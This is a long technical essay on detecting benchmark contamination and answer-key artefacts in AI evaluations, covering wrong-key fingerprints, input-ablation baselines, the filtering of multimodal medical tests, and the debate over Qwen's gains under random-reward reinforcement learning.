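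On SWE-bench Verified, the suspicious evidence was which tasks GPT-5.2 passed, not the total score. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and the ceiling would be about 84% even if all of the roughly 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found were impossible.

### Wrong keys as a fingerprint

Suppose a model scores 490 on the test with 30 wrong keys. Even if it matched all 470 correct keys, it must have matched at least 20 of the wrong ones. A model that had memorised the answer key would do this easily.

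To work out how likely this is without a leak, the auditor needs the probability that a model with no access to the key agrees with a wrong one. With four options, a model that misses the true answer and picks at random among the other three agrees with the wrong key one time in three. If this happens independently on all 30 items, the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least 20) = Σ C(30, k) (1/3)^k (2/3)^(30−k), for k from 20 to 30

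This comes to about 0.00019, or 1 in 5,200. In one respect 1/3 is too high, because a model that can answer the questions correctly will rarely match a wrong key.

But 1/3 may also be too low. Wrong keys often come from mistakes that models make too, such as a common misconception or a slip in a calculation. In the cybersecurity audit, when at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, the official answer was right 65.4% of the time. So models share mistakes with each other, and they may share them with test writers. Land and Bikel also found that some wrong labels came from older automatic judges, whose errors a newer model might repeat. If the mistakes are predictable, a method that predicts them can legitimately score above 470, so 470 isn't a strict ceiling.

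The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of matching enough wrong keys to score 490 |
|---|---|
| 30 wrong keys, each matched with probability 1/3 | 0.02% |
| Probability 0.38 instead | 0.14% |
| Probability 1/2 instead | 4.9% |
| Probability 1/3, but the 30 items are ten errors copied three times each | 2.0% |
| Probability 1/3, but only 20 of the 30 keys are really wrong | 9.2% |

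Land and Bikel found that mistakes from older datasets had been copied into many generated variants of the same question. A model that makes such a mistake once will probably make it every time, so the copies shouldn't count as independent evidence.

A better approach is to measure the agreement rate on the same items, using models that could not have seen the key. Land and Bikel did something close to this with 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted two curves, one in which stronger models are more likely to match the official answer and one in which they are less likely. If the second curve fits better, the official answer is probably wrong. GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 items ranked most suspicious by this method as wrong.

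Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which rates the quality of other models' answers, matched 78% of the wrong labels that the method detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Most models should have low agreement with these labels because the method selects items on which strong models reject the official answer, but this doesn't explain why one model agrees twice as often as others of its kind. Land and Bikel suggest either accidental contamination or training and model selection tuned too closely to public benchmarks. They say it is impossible to tell which from the models' responses alone.

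The fingerprint can also count in a model's favour. When auditors correct wrong answer keys, a model that worked out the true answers gains points on those items, while one that memorised the old keys loses points. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had three lexicographers review a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence. They changed 211 official answers, enough to compare a model's scores under the old and new keys. A gain on these items would be weaker evidence that the model worked out the answers, because a panel of AI models chose which items to review, and models tend to flag answers they disagree with.

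Unlike a comparison of totals, this test works on models that score below the ceiling. A model with a mediocre total that matched 25 of the 30 wrong keys would be very suspicious. If the chance of a match were 1/3 per item, the probability of at least 25 matches would be about 1 in 40 million.

### Allowing for sampling error

Both the score and the ceiling can be off by chance, and how to allow for this depends on where the ceiling came from. If the auditor has reliable soft labels for the test items themselves, the ceiling for those items is known and only the score can be off by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an honest model beats the ceiling by t or more on n independent items is at most exp(−2nt²). An honest model therefore has at most a 5% chance of beating the ceiling by 5.5 percentage points or more on 500 items. On 10,000 items, the same 5% limit applies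 to an excess of about 1.2 points.

If the ceiling comes from a separate sample, its own error has to go into the comparison. For a score s and an estimated ceiling c with standard errors SE(s) and SE(c), the gap in standard errors is

z = (s − c) / √(SE(s)² + SE(c)²)

Suppose the auditors had checked only 100 randomly chosen keys and found six wrong. The estimated ceiling would still be 94%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The score of 98% has a standard error of about 0.6 points if the 500 questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool. The four-point gap is then only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. Checking all 500 keys removes the sampling error from the ceiling.

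It doesn't remove mistakes by the auditors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot replies. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but at least two of three judges agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a follow-up audit that relied on AI judges put the share of wrong labels between 42% and 87%, depending on which set of images was used to estimate the judges' error rates. When estimates vary this much, it is safest to compare the score with the highest plausible ceiling.

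## Running the test with inputs removed

Estimating a ceiling requires soft labels or a carefully checked answer key. An auditor who has neither can remove an input that the answers depend on and run the test again. The new score is an ablated-input baseline. If the remaining inputs contain no clues, the ceiling falls to chance, which is easy to calculate. A score clearly above chance must then come from another channel.

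The remaining inputs usually contain some clues, though. The score then reflects a mix of artefacts, contamination and clues that the test's designers would accept, and separating these takes further evidence.

### Hypotheses without premises, options without questions

Researchers working on natural language inference made this kind of baseline well known in 2018. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model should need both sentences to do this. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got about 67% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset on which guessing gets about a third right. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses and often used negation to write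 contradictions, so words like "nobody" and "never" helped predict that label. Poliak and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), tried the same approach on ten datasets, and on a number of them it did better than always choosing the most common answer.

Both teams trained their classifiers on the datasets' training examples. The classifiers had never seen the test questions, so their success pointed to artefacts rather than memorised answers.

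Results from large language models are harder to interpret because the models were trained on much of the web and may have memorised the test questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four models only the answer options from three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this. The models could sometimes work out a plausible question from the options, which is a real skill, though not the one the tests were meant to measure.

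Something as simple as an option's length can also give the answer away. For *OMNIVCBENCH*, a test about figures from cell-biology papers, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried having language models write the wrong options. In one trial set, the correct option was the longest of the six in 57% of the questions, so a program that always picked the longest option would score about 57% without understanding any of the text. The wrong options in the released test are instead mistakes that models made when they saw the figures, edited to match the correct answer in length and style.

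### Setting up the run

The auditor should remove a part of the input that is needed for the answer and whose use the test is supposed to measure. This might be an image, the end of a mathematics problem or a column in a table of patient records.

Deleting the input is simplest, but the prompt then looks unusual, and a model may do badly for that reason alone. Substituting a blank image keeps the format. An image from another question looks normal but contains wrong information. Suppose a test asks whether X-rays show a fracture, and half of them do. If the auditor swaps the X-rays at random, a model that reads them perfectly will be right half the time. If the auditor always swaps in an X-ray with the opposite answer, the same model will score zero.

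*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with mismatched images on 100 open-ended questions about chemistry experiments. The average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, and every model lost at least 12.9 points, so all of them were using the images. But part of the drop may have come from the wrong images misleading the models, so 19.3% is a poor estimate of what they could score from the text alone. There is also no obvious chance level to compare it with, because the markers gave each answer between 0 and 3 points. Marking each answer against the scoring guide for a different question could provide a baseline.

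For multiple-choice tests, one divided by the number of options is often the wrong chance level. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a test made from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and puzzles, uses a chance level of 25.9% because some questions have fewer than four options. The auditor should also check what a constant answer would score. If the correct option is always the third one, a model that always picks the third option gets 100%, no matter which inputs the auditor removes. Shuffling the options fixes this. When Dang and colleagues shuffled the options but kept the images, accuracy changed by only 0.33 points on average.

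The auditor also has to decide whether to tell the model that something is missing and whether to let it decline to answer. These choices can change the result a great deal. At one extreme, on five of the six benchmarks in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues told models to choose exactly one answer and didn't mention the missing images. At the other, *CausalSpatial* (2026), a test of predicting what happens when objects move, offers "Not sure" as an option and counts it as wrong.

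Without the images, four models scored between 9.5% and 18.2% on *CausalSpatial*, compared with 28.6% for random guessing. The paper concludes that models cannot use shortcuts to answer its questions. But the models chose "Not sure" on 27 to 65% of the questions, which would push even a random guesser's score below chance. They were right on about a quarter of the questions they did answer, which is no sign of a shortcut either, but it is unknown how they would have done on the rest if forced to choose.

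A low score may only mean that the model didn't try, so an auditor who wants to know how much information is available should run several versions of the test and keep the highest score, adjusted for the number of versions.

### What models kept without images

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical benchmarks and three general ones, two of which use videos. They deleted the images or video frames and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including instructions to answer from the image. The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range.

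Part of the score that remains without images comes from chance. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 70% on such a test with images would still score about 50% by guessing at random, which is about 71% of its original score.

The figures also vary more between models than the averages suggest. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, models scored more points without images than the images added, but counts elsewhere in the paper don't fit this. Gemini 3 Pro got 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions (38%) right without images and 77.8% right with them, so it kept slightly less than half its score. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, it kept 47% of its score. These counts may come from different runs than the figures behind the claim.

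The prompts also named the benchmark. In a side experiment, including the name raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no information about any particular answer, so Asadi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that models learned the benchmarks' patterns, and some leaked test questions, during training. A milder explanation is that the model can infer from the name what kind of question to expect.

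The strongest evidence of artefacts is the text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions. It has only 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while some of its competitors have hundreds of billions. It still beat all the frontier models on the held-out questions, although they were given the X-rays and it was not. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. The result also doesn't make the text-only model a better radiologist than the people it beat, since it had trained on questions from the same source.

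A small model trained in this way learns patterns in the test, so it can find artefacts that a general-purpose model misses, and memorisation is unlikely to explain its score. A frontier model that does well without images, however, may be using artefacts, memory, medical knowledge or all three.

### Telling the model to guess

Before 2026, people who wanted to find questions that don't need their image often told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they removed the image without telling the model. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

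They suggest that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise, it behaves as if it had seen an image, and in doing so picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark. This is possible, but the experiment covers only one model and includes no analysis of its internal workings. The instruction to guess may simply have led the model to put less effort into the question.

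A check that asks for guesses can miss questions that a model can answer without the image. MicroVQA used a check of this kind to remove shortcuts, but GPT-5.1 still answered 456 of the benchmark's 1,042 questions (about 44%) correctly without images.

Models often answer as if a missing image were there. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, such as one asking for the number on a licence plate. On average, frontier models described the imaginary image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this to between 90 and 100% for most of them. Because answers may look normal even when an upload fails, an auditor should also check that the images arrive in the ordinary run.

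### How much of the cleaning is luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair a benchmark, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model that is to be compared without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
3. Run the models with images on the questions that are left.

They also describe an optional step, which they didn't use here, of training a text-only model and removing the questions it gets right as well.

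Discarding every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without the image removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. This filter would also remove a large part of a perfect test, so these figures don't show that three quarters of the questions are faulty. If the text contained no clues and three models guessed independently among five options, all three would be wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the filter would remove the other 49%. With four options, which is how Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro, it would remove 1 − 0.75³, or 58%.

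Real models don't guess independently. If all three always made the same guess, the filter would remove only 20% of a perfect five-option test. The share of removals due to luck is therefore uncertain, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose all three models can answer the same MedXpertQA-MM questions without the image and guess independently on the rest. Their average score without images was 43.7%, which would mean they can answer about 30% of the questions. The filter would then remove 64% of the test, and more than half of those removals would be due to lucky guesses.

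The real figure is 74%, so this calculation leaves something out. The three models got different questions right more often than the calculation predicts. They may have memorised different questions, or tend towards different guesses on the ones they can't answer. Asadi and colleagues say that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily reflect poor quality, and they list leaked data and statistical patterns among the possible reasons. They don't subtract the share that chance alone would remove.

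A stricter removal rule makes lucky guesses matter much less. Dang and colleagues removed only the questions that all five of their models got right without the image. If five models guessed independently at random, they would all be right on about one four-option question in a thousand, or two or three in a test of 2,548. The rule removed 497, almost a fifth of the test. The average score with images fell by only 3.9 points, and the ranking of the models didn't change. However, the rule keeps any question that only one model has memorised.

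### Why scores fall after cleaning

Scores were much lower on the cleaned benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below the 20% that guessing would give. That 15.4% is not a measure of the model's true ability to interpret microscope images, because the filter lowers scores even when a test has no faults.

Suppose a model can read half of the images in a perfect five-option test. On the other half, it makes the same guess as it would without an image, and a fifth of these guesses are right, so it scores 50% plus 10%, or 60%. Cleaning removes every question that the model would guess correctly without the image. On the remaining questions, it still reads half of the images correctly, but all its guesses are wrong, so its score falls to 50% even though neither the model nor the quality of the questions has changed.

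The effect is larger when the text contains useful clues, such as a case history that makes one diagnosis much more likely. Cleaning leaves only the cases where the models' text-based answers were wrong, so a model that gives sensible weight to the case history will now do worse than one that ignores it.

Models often repeat the answer they gave without the image. Dang and colleagues found that 42% of the errors models made with the image matched their earlier answer, and interpreted this as models ignoring the image. Some of these matches must be accidental, since two unrelated wrong answers to a four-option question agree a third of the time. But on a cleaned benchmark, every repeated answer is an error by construction.

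Cleaning doesn't always lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on MMMU-Pro before cleaning and 68.2% after. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures, and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning. Even these comparisons need care. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but after cleaning the two models that swapped places were 5 questions apart on MMMU-Pro and 10 apart on MedXpertQA-MM, both well within sampling error. A more solid result is that GPT-5.1 lost the eight-point lead it had over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full MMMU-Pro.

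### Exam skills or memory

Dang and colleagues argue that we should expect a good exam candidate to score high even without images. They gave five models the text of each question but not the diagram, chart or map. Average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.5%, still twice the chance level, and Gemini 3 Pro got 64.0% without the images. A student who can't see the figure can also rule out impossible options and use what they know about the subject.

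Human reviewers, assisted by an AI model, had judged that only 7.3% of the questions could be answered from the text alone. If the models had got all of those right and guessed the rest, they would have scored about 31%. The other 20 points of their actual score must come from partial clues, knowledge of how such exams work, or memory.

Dang and colleagues sorted the answers that two of the models gave without images. They classed 63% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's as based on subject knowledge or ruling out options. None of Claude Sonnet 4's answers included a claim to remember the question, but about 10% of Gemini 3 Pro's did. Of those, 54% were correct, compared with 68% of its answers based on reasoning. Dang and colleagues checked the 253 claims against the original exams and found 56 exact matches. Removing these questions from the test changed the average score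 with images by 0.06 points.

This makes it unlikely that recognised memories account for most of the score. It doesn't rule out contamination, although Dang and colleagues say it does, because the classification relies on what the models wrote, and a model can give a plausible reason for an answer it remembers. The imaginary X-rays and licence plates in *Mirage* show that written reasoning can have little to do with the available evidence.

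Removing the 56 questions could not have revealed much either, because they make up only about 2% of the test. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had answered all of them correctly purely from memory, removing them would have lowered its score of 86.3% by 0.3 points. The 56 matches do show that the model had seen at least some of the exams.

A more direct check would be to repeat the experiment with equally difficult exams written after the models' training ended. If accuracy without images stayed at about 50%, exam skills would be the better explanation, while a sharp drop would point to memory.

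### Comparing drops between models

The share of its score that a model keeps when inputs are removed is a convenient summary, but it depends on the chance level and on how good the model is. Subtracting the chance level from both scores before dividing corrects for the first.

| Test and model | Chance level | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
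| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 20% | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| VMMU, average of five models | 25.9% | 72.7% | 51.5% | 71% | 55% |
| OMNIVCBENCH, GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.7% | 57.3% | 34.7% | 61% | 44% |

For the last row, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a sample of 300 questions with and without the cell-biology figures. The questions come from papers published between 2011 and 2017, so the model may know some of the findings. Li and colleagues say its score without figures may have come from memorised papers, general biology knowledge or clues in the answer options.

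Two small open models did no worse on the same questions without the figures. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 23.0% with them and 24.0% without, and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 20.3% and 21.7%. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost 22.6 points without the figures, so the small models' results don't show that the questions can be answered without them. The small models were close to chance in both runs and apparently got little from the figures. To tell a bad test from a weak model, an auditor needs at least one model that does well on the full version.

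### Runs that can't reveal a leak

Some runs with inputs removed would give a low score no matter how badly the test had leaked. *CausalSpatial* includes a run in which models see only the answer options. In almost two thirds of its questions, the options are "Yes", "No" and "Not sure". Even a model that had memorised the answer key couldn't tell from these options which question it was being asked. A low score in this run shows that the options contain no clues to the answers, but it can't rule out contamination.

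The same problem arises when a test asks the same thing about every image, for example which substance produced a given spectrum. Without the images, all the questions are identical, and the best anyone can do is give the most common answer every time. A model that had memorised which answer belongs to each image would also drop to chance level, because it needs the image to recall the answer. An auditor could wrongly conclude that its score with the images came from reading the spectra.

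Running a test without its images can also be uninformative if the test has already been filtered. If the filter removed every question that certain models answered correctly without images, those models will do badly without images on what is left. MMMU-Pro removed only the questions that earlier text-only models could solve, so the three later models that Asadi and colleagues used for cleaning still got between 45 and 50% right without the images.

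## Truncated questions and random rewards: the Qwen mathematics case

Researchers also removed parts of questions to investigate a strange result with Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The result came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, and the program gives correct responses a reward of 1 and the others 0. Training then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average.

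Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Its score rose from 49.4% to 78.5%. In another run, they replaced the check with a coin toss, so every response had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. The score still rose to 70.8%.

When rewards are assigned by coin toss, the mutual information between reward and correctness is zero, so a model can't learn from them which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove this by comparing two training runs with the same questions and the same coin tosses but different answer keys. Nothing in the training uses the key, so the model writes the same responses, gets the same rewards and ends up identical in both runs. The source of the extra 21 points must have been in the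 model already or in the training questions, which didn't include answers.

Shao and colleagues also got a 24.1-point gain by rewarding only responses that matched a wrong answer. That result is harder to interpret, because identifying the wrong answers requires knowing the correct ones.

With random rewards, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo barely improved or got worse. Qwen's gain also depended on the age of the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US school competition, random rewards added 10.2 points to its score. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the substitutes for true rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

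### A low starting score

Part of the gain came from the way Shao and colleagues measured the starting score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same model before any training, with and without its official chat template, the standard wording and markers that present a question as part of a conversation. The model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with coin-toss rewards therefore raised the model roughly to a score it could already reach without the template.

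In their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues also report that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least exceed the gain from better prompting alone.

So random rewards only had to get the model to perform as well with the template as without it, which didn't require teaching it anything new. This leaves open why the model scores 72% in the first place, and whether it solves the problems or remembers them.

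### Completing questions from their opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected contamination, so they cut each question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and had the model continue it, generating the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step. They then checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether it contained the right answer.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the maths model, received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. From the same words, Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

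The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of the question exactly.

| Test and number of questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83) | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
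| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

We can't calculate how often a model would guess the rest of an unseen question word for word, but we can estimate it from the newer tests. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen completed none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions, so the rate for unseen questions like these is probably below 3%. It completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions. More predictable questions probably don't explain the difference, because Llama completed only 3.8% of the same set. Completions from 80% of the text are less informative because competition questions often end in stock phrases. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions from that point.

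A low completion rate doesn't show that a model never saw the questions. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of their text. Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba made by training the base model further, completed 7.4%. It had presumably been exposed to the questions through the base model's training, but it was much less likely to continue them word for word.

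The model's answers support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text, 63.8% with 80% of the text, 53.6% with 60% and 41.2% with 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered 4 of 30 correctly at all four lengths.

Wu and colleagues contrast this with Llama 3.1 8B, which answered about 2% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. But that model got only 1.6% right with the complete questions, so its score had little room to fall. The version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions is a better comparison. It scored 43.6% with complete questions and 7.4% with 40% of the text, so it kept about a sixth of its score, while Qwen kept more than half. Likewise, Qwen's answer rate on LiveMathBench fell to 2% at the 60% cut, but it was only 7% with complete questions, so the completion rates are stronger evidence on that test.

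### RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues then looked for a test that Qwen could not have memorised. They wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, joined by 1 to 20 operations. Because the numbers and operations are random, a long expression is very unlikely to have appeared anywhere before. They called the result RandomCalculation.

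They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, and did the same with ten-step problems. Many answers have long decimals, so the model would almost never have earned a reward for an exact match. They therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75.

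With these rewards the model improved steadily, and its average eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable. The model made small gains on the five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on the ten-step problems. When they inverted the rewards, performance collapsed.

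"Reasoning or Memorization?" concludes that the results rule out mathematical ability as the explanation and point to contamination. That goes too far, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its age. It consists of long decimal arithmetic, which the model does badly, while MATH-500 problems often have short answers. Random rewards may have failed because the model had no reliable skill for them to bring out. A better control would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

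### How coin tosses can strengthen a habit

Both sides of the dispute have given the same explanation of how random rewards change a model. The training method, GRPO, uses a rule called clipping to limit how much a reward can change the probability of each token. Once the probability has moved by more than about 20% in the direction the reward favours, further pushes in that direction have no effect.

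With coin-toss rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally common. For a token with a probability of 50%, the clipping limits are 40% and 60%, so clipping can block pushes in either direction. For a token at 85%, the limits are 68% and 102%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so clipping blocks only downward pushes, and the token becomes more likely on average. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

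Wu and colleagues think that this strengthens memorised answers. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues apply the same idea to habits of reasoning. Their main example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code while solving problems, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code more than 90% of the time.

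But more code can explain only part of the gain. If the model had used code in every answer and its code answers had stayed as accurate as before, it would have scored 60.9%, achieving about half of the actual gain. The explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B even less well. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mirage or Method?* that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 16.7 points while code use rose only from 89.1% to 94.2%. True rewards raised the score by 30.2 points, and code use fell to 12.4%.

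Clipping isn't necessary for these gains either. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect, but 5 of 30 runs with random rewards still gained more than ten points. Without clipping, the random pushes cancel out on average but not within a single run, so runs drift in different directions and a few end up better.

### Gains on questions nobody had memorised

*Mirage or Method?* proposes, as an alternative to the contamination explanation, that random rewards work when the model already has the skill a task needs. The paper measures existing skill by giving a model several attempts at each problem and counting the problems it gets right at least once. A model may have a skill but use it unreliably, and training can then make the model more consistent.

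The best evidence comes from the Operation tasks in KOR-Bench, which ask a model to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on these tasks from 27.2% to 53.6%, and the instruction-trained Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. In the truncation test, neither Qwen nor the base version of Llama completed a single Operation question, wherever the researchers cut the questions. KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after the release of both model families, so memorised questions are very unlikely to explain the gains.

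Some of these gains may only reflect better formatting. When the researchers rewarded responses just for following the required format, Llama gained 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 it gained from random rewards. Qwen gained 10.0 points from format rewards and 26.4 from random ones, so formatting could explain a smaller share of Qwen's gain.

On most tasks that the paper classes as unfamiliar, random rewards had little effect or lowered scores. Qwen's score on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, fell by 12.5 points. But there were exceptions, such as SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Qwen's score rose by 8.7 points from 1.5%.

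Mao and colleagues went further and removed the problems from the training data. They instructed a late version of OLMo-2 to solve the maths problem, but put random tokens where the problem should have been. They rewarded each response by coin toss. After 500 training steps, they tested the model on 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems. Its score rose from 20.5% before training to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs.

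The training inputs contained no problems, the rewards contained no information about correct answers, and the test problems were new. When Mao and colleagues also left out the instruction, all 32 runs ended between 14.5% and 23%. This suggests that the instruction led the model to produce mathematical reasoning, which the random rewards could then strengthen or weaken. The random tokens also differed slightly between the two conditions, because the version without the instruction excluded digits and words such as "solve".

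OLMo-2's developers had included many school arithmetic problems late in its training, which is a reason not to expect the same result from a model without such practice. Practising this kind of task is not contamination in the sense of having seen the test.

The scoring may exaggerate the improvement. Mao and colleagues' main scorer accepts a number in several positions and otherwise falls back on the last number in the response. In their experiments with real arithmetic questions, 15 runs with random rewards ended at or above 50% on this scorer. Under a stricter rule that required the answer on a line in the requested format, none of those 15 reached 50%, and 11 scored zero.

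Starting scores can also be too low. An earlier version of OLMo-2 often answered the question and then invented another one, and the scorer took a number from the invented question as the answer. When everything from the start of the new question onward was ignored, the model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. A model can therefore seem to have learned mathematics when it has mostly changed how it presents its answers, as with Qwen's chat template.

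### The best of 32 runs

The 68.5% is the highest of 32 final scores. The average was 17.5%, which is below the starting score, so someone who trains the model once this way should expect it to get slightly worse. Four runs gained more than ten points, and eight ended at 5% or lower.

Choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, so the choice is itself a small channel for information about the answer key. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of 32 runs can reveal at most log₂ 32, or 5, bits about it.

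The best run got 137 of 200 questions right (68.5%), compared with 41 (20.5%) before training. If each answer still had an independent 20.5% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least 137 right would be less than 1 in 2¹⁵⁴. By the message bound, a 5-bit choice can raise that to at most 1 in 2¹⁴⁹. With luck alone, the best of the 32 would typically score about 26%. So the best run produced many more answers that the scorer accepted, and the 5-bit choice can't explain the increase.

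The choice of run does determine what a reader learns about the training method. Mao and colleagues note that a single bit is enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one. Here, using 5 bits to choose the run turned an average loss of 3 points into a reported gain of 48. The result shows that random rewards can lead to a high score, but nobody would have known which run to keep without the answer key.

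One remedy is to choose the best run on 100 of the questions and report its score on the other 100. This would remove the luck from the chosen run's score, but it wouldn't show how often training succeeds. For that, a reader needs the average or the full list of results. The 5 bits also leave out earlier choices. Mao and colleagues had picked some of their training settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs.

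### Memory or skill

The truncation test is good evidence that Qwen memorised many MATH-500 questions, and often their answers too. It doesn't show how much of the 72% depends on memorisation, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised.

The random-reward experiments show only that the reward was not the source of the improvement. They can't show whether it came from memory or skill, since the model has both before training starts. The KOR-Bench and OLMo-2 results show that random rewards can raise scores even when the model hasn't memorised the questions. *Mirage or Method?* concludes from its own results that contamination is not the underlying cause, but a gain on KOR-Bench doesn't show what caused the gain on MATH-500.

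*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, argues that its training data was uncontaminated because none of its datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't answer Wu and colleagues, whose concern is the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

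A more direct test would split MATH-500 into questions Qwen can complete from their opening words and questions it can't, then compare the gains from random rewards on the two groups. A much larger gain on the first group would suggest that the gain comes from memory, although those questions might also be easier. To check, researchers could change the numbers in each problem so that the method stays the same but the remembered answer is wrong. If the gain came from skill, most of it should remain.

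## Finding label leakage in predictive models

When a model predicts an outcome from a table, a scan or a radio signal, an auditor often has the training data and enough computing power to retrain it. The auditor can then alter the labels, the features or the split between training and test data and see how the score changes. By contrast, outsiders can't retrain Qwen from scratch with MATH-500 left out.

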